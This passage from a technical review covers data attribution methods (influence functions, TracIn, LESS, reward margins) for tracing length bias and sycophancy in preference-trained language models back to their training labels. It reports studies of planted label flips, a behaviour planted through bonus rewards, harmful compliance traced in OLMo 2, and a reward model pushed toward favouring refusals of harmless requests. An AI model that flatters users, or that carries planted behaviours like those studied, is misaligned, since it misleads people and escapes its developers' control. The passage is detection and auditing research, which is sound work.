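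The reference model is frozen and has no gradient, so it affects the score only through the margins. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. This includes the pair with the flattering but correct answer about boiling water, however strongly the SFT model already prefers that answer, because the margin measures only how much that preference has changed since the start.

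Response length also affects the scores, regardless of what the model learns from a pair. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. If the gradients of different tokens pointed in unrelated directions, a response four times as long would have a gradient about twice as large. Long pairs can therefore dominate a ranking by dot product, which complicates tracing length bias. SFT losses usually average over tokens, which has the opposite effect. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *LESS* that dot products heavily favored short SFT examples and led to worse data selection.

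When two responses share tokens, the gradients from those tokens can cancel. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, the rejected response is "The capital of France is Paris." and the chosen one is "The capital of France is Paris, and what a thoughtful question!" The tokens and their contexts are identical up to the word "Paris", so their gradients cancel exactly, leaving only the compliment. If the compliment came first, every later token would have a different context, and the gradients would cancel only partially. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the difference between the two responses' gradients in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They found that more than 90% of its entries were close to zero, which they attribute to shared tokens. Query pairs with a long common opening should therefore give a cleaner direction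 for a trait than two independently written answers.

### Training stops before any optimum

Influence functions assume a converged model, but preference training often runs for only one to three epochs (passes through the data). The DPO loss may also have no minimum. If the model can order every pair correctly, it can always lower the loss further by widening the margins.

Stopping training early changes which pairs matter. If the eight length pairs are DPO data, $w$ starts at 0 and all eight have equal weight. At the optimum, the two pairs with a shorter chosen response have three times the weight of the others, so an influence function evaluated there overstates their influence in a short run. Sasaki and Sato also saw weights become more uneven on real preferences. They added up each pair's weight over the course of training on 1,000 pairs. In GPT-2 models, the top tenth of pairs held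 about 11% of the total at first, close to an even split, and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the weight became concentrated within three epochs, so it is hard to predict how uneven the weights will be in a given run.

The alternative is to follow the training run itself. One step of plain gradient descent on pair $z$, with learning rate $\eta_t$, changes $f$ by roughly $-\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$. Adding this up over the steps that used the pair gives its total contribution:

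$$\Delta f(z) \approx -\sum_{t\,:\,z \text{ used at } t} \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t).$$

This is TracIn, a method from 2020. It needs neither a Hessian nor an optimum, and in practice people approximate the sum with a few saved checkpoints. TracIn counts only the direct effect of a step on one pair and ignores how that step changes the gradients of all later steps.

### LESS, adapted to DPO

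Xia and colleagues developed LESS, a version of TracIn with three changes, to select SFT data for a particular skill. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step using its past gradients, so LESS replaces the training gradient with the Adam update. It also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity to remove the effect of length. Finally, it computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter and compresses them to 8,192 numbers by random projection. The checkpoints come from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data.

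In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri adapted this to DPO as a baseline for their own activation-based method. They studied OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction such as a word limit. They trained an adapter for four epochs on about 19,000 of the 378,000 DPO pairs (5%). Their query set had 150 such prompts, each with a harmful response marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. They then computed the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair in the full dataset, which requires running the model on both responses. A training pair whose gradient aligns with those of the queries makes harmful compliance more likely, so they scored each pair by this alignment and averaged the scores over several checkpoints. Scoring the whole dataset took 128 hours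 on an H100 GPU.

Using LESS to explain a trait requires care because its scores describe a small adapter, trained in a warm-up run on a twentieth of the data, rather than the released model. Xia and colleagues needed the warm-up because they were choosing data for a future run, but someone investigating a finished model could use checkpoints from the actual run if the developers saved them. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but with plain gradients it also cancels the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so a pair the model has already learned scores as high as an unlearned pair whose gradient points the same way. Adam's running averages keep some of that information, but in a form that is hard to interpret.

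Other variants change what the gradients are compared with. *ProDS* (2025) takes the query gradient from DPO pairs and the training gradient from the SFT loss, so it can score SFT examples against a preference. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) scores DPO pairs during training by comparing each pair's gradient with the average of the current window of pairs. This can expose pairs whose gradients oppose the majority's, such as isolated label errors. It works poorly for a trait that much of the data shares, because the trait is then part of the average.

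### Attribution across SFT, reward modeling and DPO

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, applied influence functions to every stage of preference training. They used three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, plus Llama-7B, and about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They first trained each model with SFT on the chosen responses, then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For PPO, they used a publicly available reward model.

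They measured five things before and after each stage:

- toxicity of the worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence
- agreement with 1,152 stereotypes about demographic groups
- failure to recognize 983 immoral actions as wrong
- accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions
- leaks of personal information that the user had asked the model to keep private

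Only the recognition of immoral actions clearly improved. The failure rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. Toxicity barely changed, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, and leaks rose by 12%. Agreement with stereotypes rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly during SFT. The authors suspect sycophancy, because the test asks the model whether it agrees with a statement.

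For attribution they used DataInf with the language modeling loss for SFT, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss for PPO, and the DPO loss for DPO. DataInf works best on small adapters, but they had trained all the weights, so they approximated each layer's total weight change with a rank-4 adapter. Each query pair consisted of the model's responses from before and after the stage. They divided every score by the largest one in its setting, flipped the sign and averaged the results. A positive average means the comparisons tended to push toward the change that occurred, whether the change was good or bad.

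| Model | Measure | SFT | Reward model for PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Stereotypes | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Privacy leaks | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Llama-7B | Stereotypes | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Llama-7B | Privacy leaks | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

For these two models, the scores fit the measurements, in which stereotype agreement rose mostly during SFT and leaks rose mostly during PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues treat this match as a cross-check of their method, but it is a weak one. On Pythia-2.8B, the stereotype score was slightly higher for the reward model (0.108) than for SFT (0.099). The scores are also divided by the largest one, so a single extreme comparison can shrink a whole average, which makes the averages hard to compare between stages. They also looked at some comparisons they had picked as likely to be harmful. The scores mostly matched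 their intuition, but they didn't retrain without any of those comparisons. They justify using DataInf partly by stating that all three losses are convex. The preference losses are convex as functions of the margin, but not as functions of a neural network's weights.

The setup does show two complications for tracing any trait. The DPO pipeline used each comparison twice, first by training on its chosen response in SFT and then by training on the pair, with the SFT model also serving as the reference. Dropping a comparison only from the DPO stage would leave its effect on the SFT model in place. For PPO, the authors say they could not perform attribution on the language model directly, so those scores apply only to the reward model. Their choice of queries helps somewhat, because the covariance formula also depends on responses that the final model writes.

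### The most useful pairs had medium scores

If influence scores were accurate over a whole training run, the pairs with the most helpful scores would be the best to train on. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers ran DPO for five epochs on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated labels. At each epoch's checkpoint, they scored all 5,000 pairs against 3,000 validation pairs, using the dot-product formula above with its sign flipped so that a high score marks a helpful pair. Then they split the pairs into thirds by score, continued training from the checkpoint on each third separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

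Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss and increased the margin. Training on the top third lowered the loss at first, but the loss later rose while the average margin kept growing. Both can rise together if a few margins become very large. For example, if ten test pairs all have a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.31. If two of the margins rise to 10 and the other eight drop to −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.6, but the loss rises to 0.78.

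Zhang and colleagues conclude that the top pairs overfit to the validation set, which is an imperfect sample of what people prefer. They propose the truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper cutoff. The pattern may have other causes. Without the Hessian, pairs with unusually large gradients get extreme scores, and some may be extreme only for that reason. A first-order estimate also predicts the initial drop in loss, but it applies to a small step from the current weights, and the loss rose later, after the model had moved away from them. These results don't show that medium-scoring pairs cause traits, because the validation set measured general preferences. Someone looking for the source of a trait would still start with the pairs that have the most extreme scores on a targeted query set.

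On Pythia-410M, selecting pairs by the exact truncated score raised the win rate against the SFT model on UltraFeedback prompts from 75.3% with all the data to 85.4%. But computing the scores for 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model took about 10 hours on one GPU. A substitute that needs no gradients took 5 minutes and gave a win rate of 86.1% on Pythia-410M. It keeps pairs with medium values of both the DPO margin and the drop in the pair's loss when the model trains further on the validation set.

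The selected pairs differed from model to model, and overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. This is because the margin and both gradients in the formula depend on the model's current weights, so the same pair can be already learned in one model, informative in another and harmful in a third. A ranking computed on a small stand-in model may therefore miss the pairs responsible for a trait in the deployed model. Xia and colleagues found that SFT data selected with a small model worked well for larger models and other families. Both findings can hold because a selection can be good for two models without being the best for either, but attribution requires the ranking itself to carry over.

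### What reinforcement learning adds to the chain

Suppose a reward model has parameters $\theta$ and the language model has parameters $\phi_t$ after $t$ updates. Extra weight on a comparison changes $\theta$ at a rate given by the influence function. The new $\theta$ changes the rewards, which change every one of the $K$ updates, and each changed update alters the ones after it. Written out, with $u_t$ for the update at step $t$,

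$$\frac{dT}{d\epsilon} = \nabla T(\phi_K)^\top \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} P_{t+1\to K}\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}.$$

The matrix $P_{t+1\to K}$ maps a change made at step $t$ to its effect at the end of training. It has to account for later updates starting from different weights, and for their using different data, since a changed model writes different responses. If SFT used the chosen responses, as in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, the comparison also changes $\phi_0$, which adds another term.

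In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the part of this chain that starts from a rollout, a response the model writes during reinforcement learning. They applied TracIn to PPO within a single round of writing rollouts and updating the model. They trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to be less toxic, dropped the rollouts with negative scores (roughly half in each round), and cut the total running time to about a quarter. They note that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, and they describe selecting comparisons for the reward model as a separate line of work.

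Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extended this across rounds with an estimate of $P$ that includes both effects. They tested it on two simulated robots by removing groups of training samples, retraining over two rounds and checking how well the scores predicted the result. The rank correlations for TracIn and the full estimate were 0.055 and 0.192 on one robot, and 0.138 and 0.218 on the other. Leaving out the effect of changed data made almost no difference, which would simplify the chain if it also held for long runs on language models. They also tried the method on a language model, but the reward came from a ready-made toxicity classifier, so there were no comparisons to trace.

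Attribution is unreliable so far even for the rollout part of the chain. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by giving a bonus reward to some rollouts that contained a made-up word. In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded rollouts had reduced the behavior on all three random seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect, so the rewarded rollouts were a real cause. But ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behavior, did about as well as the attribution methods, and the scores for individual rollouts changed from one seed to the next.

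None of these methods traces a trait back to the comparisons, and as of late 2026 no published method appears to do so. To find out whether a set of comparisons caused a trait in a model trained this way, someone has to edit the set, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again.

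## Can influence scores find labels biased toward length or sycophancy?

Nobody knows which labels in a real preference dataset are biased, so high-scoring comparisons can't be checked against a list of known biased labels. To create such a list, Min and colleagues corrupted some of the labels in HH-RLHF, then tested whether influence scores could identify the corrupted ones.

### Planting the bias

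For length, the researchers drew 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of the dataset. They took a fifth of these and swapped the labels wherever the shorter response had won, which flipped 984 labels, or 6.56% of the 15,000. For sycophancy, they averaged ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, which each scored responses from 1 to 5. They swapped a label if the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one, but by less than 1.5 points. This flipped about 626 of another 15,000 labels, or 4.17%. The ratings are rough, with a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings on a sample of 100 responses, though the two human raters had a correlation of only 0.62 with each other.

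The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each dataset and computed influence scores using DataInf with compressed gradients. The length query set had 2,629 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and the sycophancy query set had 171 held-out pairs in which the chosen response was rated less sycophantic. The detector flags every training pair whose influence score exceeds a threshold.

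### Influence scores against other detectors

A ROC curve plots the share of flipped pairs that a detector catches against the share of unaltered pairs it wrongly flags, as the threshold goes from strict to loose. The AUC is the area under this curve.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
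| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the query pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest query pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Confidence depends only on the margin. The two distance methods compare the reward model's internal activations on a training pair with those on the query pairs. For these, Min and colleagues reported whichever layer had the best AUC, which no one could pick without already knowing which labels were biased. Even with this advantage, the distance methods did much worse than influence scores.

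They also showed GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three worked examples and asked which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 14.8 and 11.9 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't improve its results. Both models date from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

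The comparison lacks a simple baseline that flags every pair in which the chosen response is longer. Every planted length flip leaves the longer response marked as chosen, so this rule would catch them all. How many false alarms it would raise depends on how often the original labels favored the longer response. That share is about 57% judging by the held-out data, or 67% judging by the number of labels that the swapping changed. The rule would then have an AUC between 0.64 and 0.69, better than every detector in the table except influence scores.

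Influence scores must therefore reflect more than which response is longer. An overall AUC of 0.80 would require an AUC of at least 0.67 among the pairs with a longer chosen response, even if the scores ranked every flipped pair above every pair with a shorter chosen response. But the advantage over the length rule depends on the query set. About 50 queries from HH-RLHF itself were nearly enough for Min and colleagues, but with their HelpSteer2 queries the AUC was only 0.620, so the length rule would probably have done better.

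### How many sound pairs get flagged

An AUC of 0.8 sounds high, but biased labels are rare in these datasets, so even a modest false alarm rate produces many false alarms. In an appendix, Min and colleagues give the true negative rate, the share of unaltered pairs that the detector correctly leaves alone, at the threshold that catches 80% of the flips. It is 66.4% for length and 48.9% for sycophancy. In numbers of pairs:

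| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped pairs caught | 787 of 984 | 500 of 626 |
| Unaltered pairs flagged | 4,709 | 7,345 |
| Unaltered pairs flagged per flip caught | 6 | 15 |
| Unaltered pairs per flip in the whole dataset | 14 | 23 |

A reviewer would have to read about 5,500 flagged pairs to find 80% of the length flips, and about 7,800 to find 80% of the sycophancy flips. Reading in random order would take 12,000 pairs in both cases. The flags therefore shorten the review, but deleting or relabeling every flagged pair would mostly affect correctly labeled comparisons.

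With stricter thresholds, a larger share of the flagged labels are true flips. Average precision is this share averaged over all thresholds. It is 0.237 for length and 0.121 for sycophancy, compared with 0.066 and 0.042 for a random order. The method is therefore better for producing a short list to read than for finding nearly every biased label.

### The original labels

Min and colleagues also trained on the original labels and had four people review the 100 highest-scoring pairs for each trait. The reviewers saw each pair's responses in shuffled order, without the labels, and chose the more helpful and honest one or called a tie.

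| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one of the top pairs for length, the user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen. The chosen response rambles for several paragraphs and gets the process wrong, while the rejected one gives the main requirements in two sentences. In a top pair for sycophancy, the user says they looked up the assistant's answer about two banks and agree with it. The chosen response thanks them effusively for their research.

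The result for length is clear. For sycophancy, the gap is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 13, and the two random samples differ from each other by almost as much. The sycophancy pairs came from a later part of HH-RLHF, with responses from more heavily trained models, so the better response may have been harder to identify. Two of the four reviewers also co-wrote the paper, although they couldn't see the labels.

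A "wrong" label here is one that these reviewers disagreed with, and people often disagree about HH-RLHF comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three experienced annotators relabeled 160 of the comparisons. Their majority contradicted the original label in 25% of them and called both responses bad in another 25%. The comparison with random pairs corrects for this general disagreement. It can't show why the original annotators made their choices, so the 47 wrong labels may include ordinary mistakes that happened to favor the longer response.

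### Planted flips and real annotators

Planted flips allow exact error rates, which a survey can't provide, but they differ from real bias in ways that could make detection look easier or harder than it is. The length rule ignores quality, so it sometimes marks a far worse response as chosen. Length presumably misleads real annotators mostly when the two responses are close in quality, and those errors are harder to spot. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise describes real label noise as concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy. This noise also makes the detector look worse in the planted test, because any biased label that was already in the data counts as a false alarm when the detector flags it.

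The query sets matched the planted bias unusually well because the same length comparison, or the same sycophancy ratings, determined both which labels to flip and which pairs to use as queries. Sycophancy in real preference data doesn't follow such a rule. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators preferred in the HH-RLHF helpfulness data, though annotators also favored truthful responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure toward agreement varies with the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness, the topic and the way annotators worked. A query set that favors less agreeable responses may therefore give high scores to comparisons that reward agreeing with a user who is right.

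Work on images suggests that mislabeled examples are harder to detect when the correct label is less clear. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabeled 20% of the handwritten nines in a dataset as fours. One score threshold caught almost 90% of them and flagged only 0.4% of the other images. The researchers also took a set of chest X-rays and marked 20% of the patients with fluid around the lungs as healthy. The mislabeled X-rays still tended to score higher than the rest, but the scores separated the two groups poorly.

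Length bias may also come partly from labels that have nothing to do with length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped HH-RLHF labels at random before training reward models. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels carried no information. A search for labels that wrongly favor long responses would miss this part of the cause.

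### Correcting a labeler instead of a label

Real bias usually comes from a person who applies it to many comparisons. Min and colleagues simulated this with two labelers, Alice and Bob, who both judge responses by a weighted sum of human ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, labels only 432 pairs and gives verbosity a negative weight. Bob labels 8,218 pairs and gives verbosity a positive weight in all five versions of the experiment. They initially agree on about 73% of Bob's pairs.

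The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used Alice's pairs as the query set. They split Bob's pairs at the median influence score and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the harmful half from the helpful half using the four ratings. They then used the classifier's weights as Bob's new weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, while the accuracy of a reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2. The same procedure with either distance method made Bob's labeling worse.

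Pooling thousands of scores in this way makes errors in individual scores matter less. But Alice and Bob share the same ratings and differ only in four weights, so a linear classifier can recover almost all of the difference between them. Two human labelers would also differ in the ratings themselves, such as how correct they think a response is.

### Relabeling the flagged pairs and retraining

Min and colleagues then relabeled the highest-scoring pairs in the corrupted datasets and retrained. They relabeled 0.5, 1, or 1.5 times as many pairs as they had flipped. They measured accuracy on the query pairs and on the remaining held-out pairs, in which the chosen response was the longer or more sycophantic one. The "both" columns in the table below average the two accuracies, weighted by the number of pairs.

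| Training labels | Shorter is better | Longer is better | Both | Less sycophantic is better | More sycophantic is better | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planted flips | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Half as many relabeled | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% | 62.0% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Same number relabeled | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 times as many relabeled | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
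| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

They emphasize the gains of 14 and 16 points on the query pairs. With the most relabeling, accuracy on those pairs exceeds that of a model trained on the original labels. They suggest this is because relabeling also corrected biased labels that were already in the original data.

The length results don't support that reading well. Every combined accuracy is below 50%, worse than chance. The model trained on the original labels picks the shorter response about equally often whether it is the better one (58.5%) or the worse one (58.2%). Either these reward models learned almost nothing about quality that carried over to new pairs, or the published table contains an error. The model trained on the planted flips doesn't look biased toward length, since it picks the shorter response in 53% of pairs. Relabeling raised this to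 63%, while human annotators preferred the shorter response in only 43%, so on these numbers relabeling mainly made the model favor short responses.

The sycophancy results are more plausible. With the most relabeling, the model got 28 more of the 171 query pairs right and 9 fewer of the other 150. That is a net improvement, but the test used few pairs, and most of them had also been used to choose which labels to change. The experiment also lacks a run that relabels the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

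A gain on the query pairs is weak evidence, because influence scores predict the loss on those same pairs. It doesn't show whether the reward model would also improve on new pairs of the same kind, on prompts from elsewhere, or on pairs that differ only in the trait. It also doesn't show how a language model trained with the new reward model would behave. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias kept their test pairs separate from their queries, but they aimed to improve general accuracy rather than change one trait. From about 8,500 comparisons of summaries, they removed the tenth that looked most harmful. Test accuracy rose by 1.5% at most, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

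### A larger test with a related score

In the closest follow-up, *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model and about 74,500 comparisons from the Skywork preference dataset. Their score, called a susceptibility, avoids the Hessian. They sampled many parameter settings close to the trained model and checked whether a training pair's loss rose and fell with the loss on a benchmark. When the two losses move together, giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. They converted these scores into a weight for each pair, swapped the labels of the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, and retrained with five random seeds.

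Their queries came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect responses in plainer and more elaborate styles. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better response was. Some of this loss was intentional, because a model that favors longer responses does too well when the better response is longer. But accuracy also fell by 1.5 points on pairs with matching styles, so the model got no better at judging content. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, a benchmark the researchers had consulted when choosing their settings.

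The worst side effect was on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, where accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one. The researchers traced this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The method had cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining shrank the drop from 44 points to 13, without changing the gain on the pairs whose wrong answer was longer or more formatted.

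These pairs are a real counterpart to the router comparison. Many of them presumably had the right label, since a full answer to a harmless question is better than a refusal, but the model also learned from them to reward length. The scores correctly identified them as a source of length bias, but reducing their weight made the model worse at something else it had learned from them.

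## Can reward margins and training dynamics find the bad labels?

Unlike influence scores, reward margins don't require a gradient for every comparison or a query set that represents the trait. Running a reward model on both responses gives the margin, and DPO computes an implicit one at every training step. A negative margin means that the model gives the rejected response a higher reward, so the label contradicts what the model has learned from the data as a whole. Many methods for cleaning preference data treat this as a sign of a labeling error. The margin also tracks influence fairly well. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between a pair's implicit margin and its influence on a general validation set. But that set came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so it presumably had the same biases.

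### Ten reward models and a vote

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 10 reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged each pair's margin across them. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average, even though all 10 models had trained on those labels. In one pair with an average of −5.86, the user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." and the rejected one suggests several strategies.

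They then sorted held-out pairs by margin and compared the original labels with GPT-4's. The two matched for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that pairs with very negative margins are mostly mislabeled, at least when judged against GPT-4's labels.

The researchers also split the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set, and the next two produced models near chance. Relabeling the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. This shows that the original labels in those tenths conflict with the rest of the data, but not that the rest is right, because the validation labels came from the same annotation process. The reward model trained on unedited labels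 scored higher on the original validation set than the models trained on relabeled data, but the latter did better overall once the tests included GPT-4's labels.

Averaging over an ensemble removes random effects of training, such as the order of the data, but not a preference that most annotators shared. The ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) likewise consist of models trained on identical data with different random seeds. If the annotators favored long responses, every model learns to favor them, so agreement among the models adds no evidence that the labels are right.

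### Confident learning

A model can memorize a wrong label and then give it a positive margin. Confident learning, a general method for finding label errors, avoids this by scoring each example with a model that did not train on it. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives that class on examples labeled with it. The method flags an example if the probability of a class other than its label exceeds that class's threshold.

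The separate thresholds help when annotators confuse classes unevenly, such as when they label wolves as dogs more often than dogs as wolves. Preference pairs have only the classes "first response better" and "second response better", and the order is arbitrary. *ROPO* (2024) points out that class-dependent noise is therefore equivalent to uniform noise. If the responses are in random order, the two thresholds are about equal, and confident learning reduces to a cutoff on the held-out margin. For example, if the model gives the recorded labels an average probability of 0.7, the method flags pairs with margins below −0.85.

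The confidence baseline that Min and colleagues compared with influence scores is a simpler version of this method.

### Following a pair through training

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) uses the whole training run instead of one final margin. It records the probability that the model gives the recorded label after each epoch. The mean of these probabilities is called confidence, and their standard deviation is called variability. For a preference pair, the probability is $\sigma(m)$, so after $E$ epochs

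$$\text{confidence} = \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma(m_e), \qquad \text{variability} = \sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(\sigma(m_e)-\text{confidence}\big)^2}.$$

Pairs with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with high variability are ambiguous to the model, and those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn. Label errors tend to fall in the hard-to-learn group, along with correctly labeled pairs that the model still gets wrong.

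The method works because networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorize exceptions later. A mislabeled comparison may therefore have a negative margin early in training and a positive one at the end. But preference training is so short that it provides few measurements for estimating the mean margin, and the standard deviation is even harder to estimate.

Checking margins very early in training doesn't work either, because every DPO margin starts at zero. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects labels during training, after a warm-up of ordinary DPO. Removing both the warm-up and a related rule that ignores uncertain cases lowered the average win rate against ordinary DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%, so correcting labels became slightly worse than leaving them alone.

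### Perplexity differences

DPO margins compare the model with a frozen reference. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the two responses directly, using log-perplexity. This is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The method takes the log-perplexity of the prompt and chosen response, then subtracts that of the prompt and rejected response. A large positive difference suggests that the label is wrong.

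In a model without preference training, the differences center on zero for both correct and swapped labels, so they reveal nothing. The method therefore has several steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the model with DPO on about 50 verified pairs.
2. Compute the difference for every training pair and fit two bell curves to the results, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones.
3. Add the most extreme pairs from both ends to the verified set, relabeling those that look wrong, and train the copy again.
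4. After several rounds, relabel every pair on the wrong side of the point where the curves cross.

Kong and colleagues swapped 10–40% of labels at random. On Golden HH, a dataset derived from HH-RLHF, swapping 40% lowered the reward accuracy of a Llama-2-7B model trained with DPO to 53.2%, and the correction raised it to 94.9%. A loss called rDPO, which adjusts for the overall noise rate without identifying individual errors, reached 90.5%. Golden HH is an easy test because better responses from another source replace the original chosen ones, so a model may only need to recognize the source. On OASST1, a harder dataset, a smaller model reached 52.4% with ordinary DPO and 68.5% with the correction.

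The number of verified pairs matters a lot. On Golden HH at 40% noise, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 verified pairs, 95.4% with 50, and 96.0% with 200.

### Implicit margins during DPO

Cho and colleagues don't need verified pairs. At each step, they take a pair's implicit margin, subtract a running average and divide by a running standard deviation. They convert the result into three weights, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. The loss uses these weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that discourages a large margin in either direction.

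They randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback. At 30%, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their method won 61.9% of comparisons against a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, while rDPO won 26.9%. This test had only 80 prompts, but the method also did well on other datasets and models.

The method was less successful at finding the flipped pairs. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the flip weight had an AUC of 0.731. In a separate test on "hard" pairs, the AUC was 0.293 with 5% of labels flipped and 0.592 with 30%. An AUC of 0.293 means that the method usually rated a flipped pair as cleaner than an untouched one. Perhaps the model already favored the wrong response on many of these pairs, so flipping the label made it agree with the model. The method also marked 26% of all pairs as probably flipped when only 5% were. Some of those labels may have been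 wrong to begin with, but subtracting the average also makes a pair look suspicious when the model merely agrees with its label less than usual.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid that subtraction. Each pair starts with a reliability weight of 1, which falls only if the model contradicts the label strongly enough, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. They also prove a limit on what any such method can find. Suppose someone knows a pair's true margin $d$ exactly and has one label, which is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The lowest possible error rate for deciding which is

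$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The error rate is 50% for a tie, 25% at a margin of 1.10, 12% at a margin of 2 and 1% at a margin of 4.6. This limit comes from having only one label per pair, so a better reward model can't remove it, but asking more people about the same pair can.

### Four reasons for a low margin

A low reward margin can come from a wrong label, a hard pair that the model misjudges, two responses of nearly equal quality, or an annotator whose values differ from the majority's. The most direct way to distinguish these causes is to collect new labels, ideally twice from the same people.

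| Reason for the low margin | What new labels would look like |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | Most people choose the rejected response |
| Hard pair | Careful or expert reviewers confirm the label |
| Near tie | People split or call it a tie, and may change their own answer |
| Minority view | People split, but each gives the same answer again |

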